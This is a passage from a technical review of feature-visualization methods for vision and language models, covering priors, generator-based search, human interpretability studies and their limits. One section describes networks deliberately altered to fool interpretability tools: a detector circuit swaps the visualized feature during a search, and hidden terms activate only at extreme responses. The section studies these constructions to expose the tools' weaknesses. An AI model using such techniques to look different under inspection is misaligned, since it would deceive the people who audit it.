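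Their method, MACO, replaces the slowdown with a fixed limit. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

Psychophysics experiments had found that people recognize objects mainly from phase, so fixing the magnitudes should lose little recognizable content. MACO also needs only two random transformations, while the earlier recipe used ten. One crops the image to a region covering about 25% of it on average, and the other adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel.

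MACO is what this report calls a range constraint, because it cannot produce an image with any spectrum other than the one it fixes, however high that image would score. The constraint is loose, since it leaves about half of the image's numbers free to vary, or roughly 75,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. By the square-root rule from the earlier toy example, a search confined to half the dimensions would still gain √0.5, or about 71%, of what an unconstrained search gains from a small step.

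Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe on 500 class visualizations for each of three networks, using three measures. The first is the distance from a visualization to real images of its class, measured in the network's internal activity. The second is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of images with a set of photographs and is zero when their measured statistics match. The third is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the images, averaged in the last column of the table.

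| Network | Method | Distance to class (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Mean accuracy of six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.3 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.8 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.2 | 38% |

MACO scored better on every measure, but by very different margins. Other classifiers recognized its images far more often, which suggests that the images contain features of the class and not just patterns peculiar to one network. Its FID was only slightly better. Both methods' images still differed greatly from photographs, even though MACO constrains its images to have the average spectrum of photographs.

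Another test, on the vision transformer FlexiViT, separated the effect of the spectrum limit from that of the transformations and recorded the logit each search reached.

| Method | Random transformations | Distance to class | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | yes | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| MACO | no | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | yes | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier | no | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

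Without transformations, MACO reached almost the same logit as the Fourier search, and its FID was slightly worse. Fixing the spectrum alone therefore did little to limit the logit or make the images realistic. The transformations cut the logit by more than half with either method, and combining them with the fixed spectrum gave the most natural images. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the images closest to photographs did not have the highest logits.

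They also recruited 174 people for a prediction task. Participants looked at visualizations of a unit and then at two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and chose the copy that would excite the unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from a control group that had seen no visualizations. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. A network may rely on features that photographs lack, and showing them may require an unnatural spectrum. A later section discusses whether the pictures are faithful to the network's normal behaviour.

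### Successors since 2025

Researchers still use these methods, often unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi run the Fourier search with random transformations for 1,000 steps. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with padding, jitter, scaling and rotation, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions instead of a sum of waves. The layers range from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and each is enlarged to full size. The search adjusts all the layers at once to get a high score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. After 100 steps, it can produce a recognizable volcano or winter street. The power in the resulting images falls off with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs.

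Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why this works, but the gradient explains part of it. The single-pixel layer affects all 50,176 positions in the image, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all of them. Fine patterns cancel in that sum and broad changes add up, so the coarse layers change faster. The full-resolution layer can still produce any image, so this too is preconditioning, and it doesn't remove the noisy maxima. The method also depends on random transformations. Fort and Whitaker shift the image by up to 56 pixels and add pixel noise, and they found that neither these changes nor the layers were sufficient alone. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the method because images from an unconstrained search exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

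VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image that produces the same distribution of responses as real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. It first takes a set of reference photographs, such as training images of the class, and records how strongly each channel in a few layers responds at every position. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of responses and measures the difference between the largest value in each, the second largest in each, and so on. A picture with 20 copies of a dog's eye would have too many high values in a channel that responds to eyes, so this objective discourages the repetition that the other methods produce.

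CLIP identified the class in 66.6% of the images VITAL made for ResNet50, compared with 12.9% for MACO, 6.7% for the Fourier recipe and 69.1% for real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 68.2% for VITAL's images and 64.8% for photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL handles complex spatial arrangements poorly and that its images look more like paintings than photographs.

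These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones for MACO. ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made for it, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. VITAL's success is weak evidence about the effect of confining a search for high scores, because VITAL optimizes for resemblance to real examples.

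### Recognizable pictures with unnatural scores

Removing the noise does not bring the predicted response back into its normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the Fourier method to a network that predicts a viewer's brain activity from video. They maximized the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Their images were grey, with a hard limit on frequency that allowed only waves coarse enough to fit on a 64-by-64 grid. The search produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines, with a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. They tested only one photograph, so the fourfold difference is a rough figure.

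Relaxing the limits slightly let noise return. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, which triples the number of free values, the response rose only to 0.343, but fine texture appeared on top of the face. In a separate comparison, they started the search at low resolution and added finer detail in stages. The face area then responded 13.3 times as strongly as the average of the other measured regions, compared with 3.6 times when the search began at full resolution. The highest-scoring image did not always look the most like a face.

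Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found a similar excess inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images in a compressed form. They searched in that compressed space with a jitter of 1, rotations of up to 5 degrees, scaling of up to 1.1, a filter that weakens high frequencies in the gradient and, for some features, total variation. For one feature, searches from several random starts produced clear diagonal brushstrokes, consistent with the diagonal compositions in the training images that activated it. Its activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of between 3 and 4 in normal operation. Two single channels, whose pictures were harder to interpret, reached 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5.

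The starting image mattered more than any of these settings. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started the search from random noise, it ended in high-frequency noise for every feature they tried, but starting from an image generated by the diffusion model gave coherent pictures. They made this comparison before tuning the other priors, so it does not prove that the full set would fail from random noise.

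## Searching with a learned model of the data: deep generator networks and their successors

Hand-written priors control local properties, such as smoothness and the strength of each spatial frequency. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image can satisfy these priors and still show pieces of bell pepper scattered across the frame instead of one whole pepper. When a search changes every pixel separately, it can raise the response more easily by adding another patch of shiny green skin than by assembling a whole pepper. In 2016, researchers began to search over the inputs of an image generator instead, so that one adjustment changes many pixels together.

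### DGN-AM: changing a code instead of the pixels

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced the method as deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM) in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. They used a generator trained to reverse part of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. At layer fc6, CaffeNet reduces a photograph to 4,096 numbers that describe the whole picture, and its last two layers compute the class scores from them. The generator reconstructs the photograph from these numbers. They trained it to produce pictures that had pixels close to the original's, produced similar responses to the original at an intermediate layer of CaffeNet, and could not be distinguished from photographs by a second network.

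The search freezes both the generator and the network under study, and changes only the latent code. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the current code through the generator to get an image.
2. Run the image through the network under study and read off the unit's response.
3. Compute the slopes backward through that network to the pixels, then onward through the generator to the 4,096 numbers of the code.
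4. Move the code a small distance in the direction that raises the response.

The backward pass through the generator turns pixel slopes into code slopes:

slope for code number j = Σ_i (slope for pixel i) × (change in pixel i per unit of code number j)

If the pixel slopes alternate between +1 and −1 and raising code number j brightens a whole patch, the products cancel, so static in the pixel gradient barely moves the code unless the generator can produce static. The images have 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 color values, so a search confined to 4,096 directions would keep about 16% of the gain from a small free step, by the square-root rule from the toy example. The share is probably higher for CaffeNet, because the network computes its class scores from the same 4,096 features.

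The code also needs limits, because the generator learned only from codes of real photographs, and its training does not determine what it draws for a code that no photograph would produce. The generator also came without a probability distribution over codes. Nguyen and colleagues penalized the code's length with a small weight of 0.005. They also clipped each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of real photographs. The lower limit is zero because the units at fc6 are ReLUs. Clipping improved the images substantially, but it treats each number separately, so it still permits combinations that no photograph would produce. DGN-AM therefore adds a crude form of density weighting to a range constraint.

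The results also depended on which layer the generator inverted. Generators that invert earlier, convolutional layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, but in this search they produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small area of the picture, so the search adjusts each area without shared information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. In an fc6 code, each number depends on the whole picture. Alternatively, the fragments may appear because convolutional codes are much longer and therefore harder to search.

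The resulting pictures of candles, lamps and lawn mowers looked more realistic than those from any earlier method, partly because the experimenters tried many settings at random and chose those that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. They also compared the pictures with the nearest training photographs, measured both in pixels and in CaffeNet's features, and found no sign that the generator had memorized its training data.

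### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to produce the same picture for a class, whatever code it starts from. For "cardoon", a plant related to the thistle, it produced close-ups of flower heads against a green background. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) proposed sampling images of a class in proportion to their probability, instead of looking for the best one.

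Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and p(c|x) the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an image within the class:

p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(c) drops out of the slope because it does not depend on the image. Langevin sampling, a standard method from statistics, repeatedly steps up the slope of the log-probability and adds random noise. If the noise matches the step size, the walk visits images roughly as often as their probability warrants and does not settle on a peak. Applied to p(x|c), it gives the update rule

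new x = x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + random noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image toward natural images in general, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the class, and the noise keeps the walk moving. In exact Langevin sampling, ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, their shared value determines the amount of noise, and an extra test rejects some steps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the test and tuned the three sizes separately. Their rule therefore samples only approximately from the distribution it was derived from, but it does place the earlier methods in one scheme.

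| Setting | What the rule then does |
|---|---|
| ε₁ = 0 and ε₃ = 0 | Climbs the classifier's confidence as if all images were equally probable, which gives fooling images |
| ε₂ = 0 | Wanders among natural images of any kind |
| ε₃ = 0 | Climbs to a peak, so variety can come only from different starting images |
| ε₃ = 0, with a bell curve for p(x) | Climbs with a penalty on the image's length, as Simonyan and colleagues did |

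DGN-AM follows the last row, with the code in place of the image.

The rule needs the slope of log p(x), which nobody can write down. Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore images after the experimenter has added noise. If R(x) is the restored image and σ the size of the noise in training, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The network's correction points toward more probable images, and it is proportional to the slope when the noise is small and the network is good enough. The method therefore never has to compute p(x) itself.

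The rule worked badly on raw pixels, where the images grew blurry and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to the 4,096-number code. A separate autoencoder for codes gave pictures no better than those of DGN-AM. The best version used the generator itself. It generated an image from the code, ran the image through CaffeNet to get a new code, and used the difference between the two codes as the correction.

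This version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Exact Langevin sampling with a step multiplier of 1 requires noise of about 1.4. Noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is too small to change a number near 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, so it can hardly explain the variety of the images. Larger amounts of noise made the pictures worse. With a small ε₁, the walk moved from one planetarium to another, but when Nguyen and colleagues removed the learned prior and changed nothing else, it stayed on one picture of a planetarium. A large ε₁ overrode the class and produced generic images.

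### How sampling differs from maximizing

A toy example shows how sampling differs from maximizing. Suppose a code consists of 4,096 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the score is ten times the first number. Maximizing the score plus the code's log-probability sets the first number to 10 and all the others to zero. Sampling from the distribution whose log-probability is that sum, up to a constant, also gives a first number near 10, but the other 4,095 vary as they do in ordinary codes. The maximized code has a length of 10, while the sampled code has a length of about 65, close to the typical length of 64 for ordinary codes.

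Unlike the maximized code, the sampled code is therefore typical in almost every respect. Yet both reach the same score on average, and that score requires a first number that an ordinary draw would exceed about once in 10²³ attempts. Sampling restores the variety that maximizing removes, but it does not by itself prevent an extreme score.

Nguyen and colleagues compared both methods with real photographs. The DGN-AM images of cardoons resembled the nine training photographs that most strongly activated the cardoon unit. The Plug and Play images had more varied compositions and resembled nine photographs picked at random from the class. Across all 1,000 classes, a separate classifier still recognized only 59.6% of the Plug and Play images, compared with 76.1% of real ones. The generated images within a class also looked more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.23, compared with 0.10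 for the photographs.

Despite their resemblance to random photographs, the generated images also differed from them in their scores. Nguyen and colleagues discarded every sample with a class probability below 97% for their displays of volcanoes and pool tables. In the earlier fooling experiments, AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%.

Sampling was useful for hidden units because they often respond to several kinds of image. For an AlexNet unit already identified as a face detector, the samples included human faces, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. A single maximized image would have shown at most one of these.

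Nguyen and colleagues also used the same method with a captioning network in place of the classifier, searching for an image that would produce a chosen sentence. Some results were reasonable, but others were unrecognizable even though their captions scored highly, so the learned prior had not eliminated fooling images. They suspected that the captioning network was easy to fool, and noted that the generator had been trained on few images of subjects such as giraffes.

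A DGN-AM search for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" failed differently, producing branches and trees without a bird, as Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's output still indicated that one was present. Such a generated picture is an on-manifold exploit, meaning that it looks natural and earns a high score without having the quality the score should measure. The generator could not have prevented this failure, because a branch without a bird is an ordinary subject for a photograph. A later section covers searches through a generator that aim to cause such errors.

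### What came from the unit and what from the generator?

The strength of these priors makes the images harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a synthetic image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained mostly on images of lawn mowers on grass may add the grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it. *Feature Visualization* makes the objection more generally, placing priors on a spectrum from unconstrained search, which avoids misleading correlations but has less to do with normal use, to real photographs, which are realistic but full of such correlations. Learned generators are close to the photographs. They produce the most photorealistic images, but it may be unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the prior.

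Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks, each on 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained normal ImageNet photographs and half contained altered copies. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then visualized all three networks with the same generator, which had learned only from normal photographs. Units for normal classes gave whole objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, false colours or blurred detail, so these properties of the visualizations do depend on the unit.

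Nguyen and colleagues also studied units whose pictures showed no complete object, such as units for dog classes that produced patches of fur. For five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", they moved the photographs that showed the object in a standard view into separate classes and trained a new network. The units for these new classes produced whole cats and whole buses with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown a standard view, so the earlier fragments probably reflected the training data and not a weakness of the generator.

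Both experiments show that the generator can draw what a unit responds to, even when the result is unnatural, but they don't rule out that it also adds details that have no effect on the response. If the response is the same with or without grass, the gradient won't remove the grass, and the background will depend on what the generator tends to produce. A direct test would be to remove the grass from the finished picture and measure the response again.

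DGN-AM drew the faces of people and animals poorly, so a picture without a clear face is weak evidence that a unit does not respond to faces. The images also got worse as the network under study differed more from CaffeNet, and they were better for GoogLeNet than for the 50-layer ResNet. The cause could be a bias toward CaffeNet's features or the difficulty of passing gradients through deeper networks, but either way comparisons between networks are unreliable. The survey acknowledges that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, and calls for rigorous ways to evaluate them.

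The experiment with altered photographs supports using the generator as an instrument, but it also shows that the generator confines the search only loosely. The generator can draw scrambled objects in false colours, which lie far from real photographs. Although it was trained on ImageNet's objects, it could also draw ballrooms and jail cells for a network that classifies scenes. Limiting the search to images this generator can produce therefore excludes static but still allows many unnatural pictures.

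### Diffusion models as the prior

Diffusion models have since replaced these generators. They suit the Plug and Play rule because they learn to remove noise, and so estimate the slope of the log-density directly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the distribution of images that stays closest to natural images, measured by KL divergence, while reaching a chosen average activation. They derived the same formula as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the unit's activation as the score, except that β multiplies the score instead of dividing it. A higher target activation requires a larger β.

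Their sampler, EnergyDPS, starts from noise like any diffusion model. At each step it predicts the finished image, computes the slope of the activation for that prediction, and adds a multiple of the slope to the normal denoising step. Zhou and colleagues applied it to DINOv3, a recent vision model. The units they visualized were features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activity with a few features from a large dictionary. These features tend to have a clearer single meaning than individual neurons do.

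For 100 random features, four people and two AI models rated sets of four images on how clearly the images shared a meaning, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 and MACO, the fixed-spectrum method, an average of 1.92. Zhou and colleagues had tuned all the methods to roughly match the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activated each feature most, and the averages were 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. The experiment is good evidence that a learned prior gives clearer pictures at the same activation, but it did not test how far the prior would limit a search for extreme activation. Zhou and colleagues also accept part of the attribution objection, agreeing that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

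Searching over text prompts is a tighter constraint. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a prompt so that a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion generates images that excite a unit in a classifier. The search can reach only images that the generator produces for some prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that this excludes features that are hard to describe in words. In their study, human raters gave DiffExplainer, a similar prompt-based method, an average rating of 1.95.

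Szokalski and Modrzejewski's method, latent visualization by optimization, studies Stable Diffusion itself and also uses it to generate the starting image. The method searches in the model's compressed space. Searching in pixels would have been about ten times slower and would have added more checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

A diffusion model does different things at different stages of denoising, so the method first finds the stages at which a feature is most often active and makes a separate visualization for up to three of them. It generates a starting image by strengthening the feature inside the model, a technique called steering, and then runs 100 steps of gradient ascent. It can also add noise before each forward pass, in the amount the model's inputs normally have at that stage, which improved the visualizations of some features and worsened those of others.

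Two penalties keep the compressed image within the decoder's working range. One applies to values beyond ±3, which the decoder rarely saw in training and turns into oversaturated colours. The other is

|mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

where z is the list of numbers that describe the compressed image. DGN-AM's length penalty pulls a code toward zero, where probability is highest but typical codes are rare. This penalty pulls it toward the spread that typical codes have. It helped with sparse-autoencoder features but not with single channels.

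After the start, only these penalties and the hand-written priors keep the image near what the model would generate. They constrain it loosely, which explains how the diagonal-brushstroke feature could rise so far above its normal range. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three stages, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4, and a plain image at the third. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and tuned the method on 30 channels and 30 features from one layer.

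### Activation against fluency in language models

Image priors of this kind supply a slope or a set of possible pictures, but usually not the probability of a finished picture. A language model does supply it for text, since it assigns a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word). Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used this in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, which searches for prompts that excite a unit inside Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. The objective for a prompt t is

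a(t) − λ · H(t)

H is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens. Fluent text has a low H, and λ sets how strongly unusual text is penalized, so this penalty is a form of density weighting applied per token.

Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so gradient ascent does not apply directly. The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it uses gradients to estimate the most promising replacement tokens for each position. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, measures them all, and keeps the best variant for each λ. After 300 rounds, the search produces a curve of the highest activation found at each level of fluency.

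For one neuron in an early layer, the curve included the points below. Perplexity is e^H, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among.

| Perplexity | Cross-entropy H | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3.7 | −0.05 |
| 82 | 4.4 | 2.59 |
| 263 | 5.6 | 3.93 |
| 2,057 | 7.6 | 5.89 |
| 156,520 | 12.0 | 6.71 |

Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection that represents Pythia's training data, have an average H of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore count prompts with H below 6 as ordinary. On these prompts, the neuron reached a little over half of its highest activation. The last step in the table raised the activation by 0.82 and made the prompt more than 10²⁰ times less probable.

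They compared the search with a scan of 100 million tokens of real text from the Pile, using 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers. For these directions, the search reached higher activations than the scan only when it was allowed to produce improbable text. When they counted only its prompts with H below 6, the scan did slightly better.

That result may be partly due to a weak search, because swapping single tokens often gets stuck. In 60 runs on another neuron, which responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the highest activation at an H below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. For this neuron, the search did find prompts of ordinary fluency that produced higher activations than the data, by 1 to 1.5 units at an H of 4. Some combined several such phrases, and others used misspellings such as "exmaple". A limit on average probability allows one odd fragment in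 otherwise ordinary text, and that fragment can be enough to raise the activation.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on a wider set of tasks and found that they still struggled to combine strong activation with fluency. The paper improved the balance in two ways. One uses another language model to generate variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the most activating tokens and uses a text diffusion model to rewrite the words around them.

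*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) focuses on the search itself. The method first builds several groups of prompts from tokens that the language model considers likely, then improves them with token swaps while keeping the groups separate, so that one early success does not displace the rest. On sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it consistently outperformed the 2024 method. Instead of always penalizing unusual text, it can also penalize a prompt only when its cross-entropy exceeds a threshold. Prompts below the threshold are then ranked by activation alone, with no advantage for more predictable text.

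## Whether natural-looking visualizations show normal behaviour

A visualization is meant to show what a unit responds to when the network processes photographs, so the network has to process the visualization much as it would a photograph. Researchers mostly judge priors by how the resulting pictures look to people, but a picture can look like a dog to a person even if the network doesn't process it that way.

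Photographs are already natural images, so the obvious alternative to optimization is to run a large collection of them through the network and look at those that excite the unit most. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* argues for optimization because it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to. Optimization adds only what raises the response, so optimizing an image for a unit that responds to eyes should produce eyes.

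A single visualization can still mislead. In an example from the article, a search produced the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search had to produce several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with fur-like texture and colour.

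### Testing the pictures on people

If visualizations isolate causes, they should help people predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example images were either visualizations made with the Distill recipe or photographs.

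The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy with the same display was 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations.

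Testing people's predictions on photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage over visualizations as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover a network's behaviour on natural inputs, which is also the behaviour at issue here. Their result doesn't rule out that visualizations are better guides to how a unit responds to unnatural images.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. One square reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Fel and colleagues later used this kind of task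 to evaluate MACO.

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Crowdworkers who saw visualizations were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. Crowdworkers who saw no examples scored 60%, and choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered gave 63%. Visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The test could have missed a small advantage, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives the unit.

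The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), again used the task of choosing between two photographs. It covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Participants were around 80% accurate when photographs illustrated what a unit responds to, and photographs were more helpful than visualizations in every comparison. Visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary one, but still less helpful than photographs.

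The test photographs had come from the extremes of each unit's responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with less extreme ones for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The highest-scoring examples of either kind are thus a poor guide to a unit's more ordinary responses. A prior that makes the highest-scoring image look better does not remove this limitation.

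### Networks built to mislead

These experiments measure how much people learn from the pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether the pictures must be connected to a network's normal behaviour, and built two kinds of network in which they are not.

The first contains what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose that F is the response of a unit for feathers and D the response of a unit for doughnuts. A small added network, E, returns 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it comes from a visualization search. A new unit A combines the three:

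A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is a constant larger than any response. Take k = 100, F = 8 and D = 3. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is max(0, −97) = 0 and the second is 8, and A copies the feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so the first term is 3 and the second is max(0, −92) = 0. A now copies the doughnut unit, the gradient flows only through that unit, and the search draws a doughnut.

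The detector E was easy to train because the search starts from noise and its images never closely resemble photographs. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues installed the circuit on every class output of GoogLeNet and gave each class the visualization of a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the doughnut unit with a filter whose weights were a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, and the search then produced the painting.

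The proof that such a circuit can always work assumes that the images in the search never overlap with photographs. Images made with hand-written priors did not come close to overlapping with them. The same detector classified 99.19% of images correctly when the visualizations came from an adversarially trained network. Visualizations found by searching through a good generator would probably be harder to detect, but the experiments used the standard method.

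The second construction needs no detector because visualizations usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50. The term has its own filter, which mixes the unit's original filter with a strong new pattern, and a negative offset that keeps it at zero for every photograph. When a search pushes the response beyond the natural range, the term switches on and the new pattern dominates the picture. With this change, all 512 units produced nearly the same visualization. The network's accuracy did not change, and it gave the same predictions as the original on 15,878 photographs from two other collections.

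An adversarially trained network was slightly harder to manipulate in this way because its responses to visualizations and photographs were closer together. Some units responded more strongly to certain photographs than to the visualization. Geirhos and colleagues therefore set the extra term to switch on at a lower response, near the 99th percentile for photographs, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

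The second construction is more troubling for natural-image priors because it depends on the size of the response, not on how the picture looks. The recognizable pictures described in the previous sections produced responses several times the normal level, so they could also activate a hidden term of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the search at a normal response might avoid this. But someone who expected that could alter the network again.

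Both constructions require a person to tamper with the network, so they show what is possible but not how ordinary networks behave. The same technique could also make a unit's most strongly activating photographs misleading.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues compared how GoogLeNet processes photographs and class visualizations to find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem. A good visualization of "cat" should excite roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. For ten classes with ten visualizations each, they calculated the rank correlation between the activity two images produce in a layer. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes.

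Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, visualizations scored close to 0. In those layers, a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end is expected because the search maximizes an output that cat photographs also activate.

To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class within these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore does not explain the visualizations' failure.

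Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network, one visualization method and a small set of class outputs. The correlation also compares activity position by position, so an unusual layout lowers a visualization's score, even though photographs of one class vary in layout too. In some early layers, photographs of the same class may be hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, which would make the scale unreliable there. These problems don't as easily explain the low scores in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. At least for these visualizations, the network reached its usual class outputs through activity unlike the activity that photographs produce.

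### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* covers what a perfect visualization could guarantee. Suppose a unit's response always lies between 0 and 1, and a search finds the exact images that give the lowest and highest responses. Someone who always guesses 0.5 for the response to a new image can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any method of predicting a unit's response from its visualizations, and for any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualizations for which the method is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. This is because two functions can share their highest and lowest points and differ almost everywhere else. The result holds for neural networks, and even for functions that are known to only rise, or only fall, as their inputs increase. Prediction becomes fully reliable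 only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

This is a worst-case result. People in the experiments did predict better than chance, so many real units must behave more regularly than the theorem requires. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of interpreting the pictures can work for one unit and fail for another, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which will happen. They also say the argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most. It therefore cannot explain why photographs helped people more than visualizations did. The difference in activity between layers is a better candidate.

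The theory suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using data from the 2023 human study. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first few steps of a search, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to people's performance, and Geirhos and colleagues treat the evidence as preliminary.

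### Starting from a photograph

Another way to keep a visualization close to normal processing is to begin with a real image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) exaggerates whatever a unit already responds to in a particular photograph. The search maximizes

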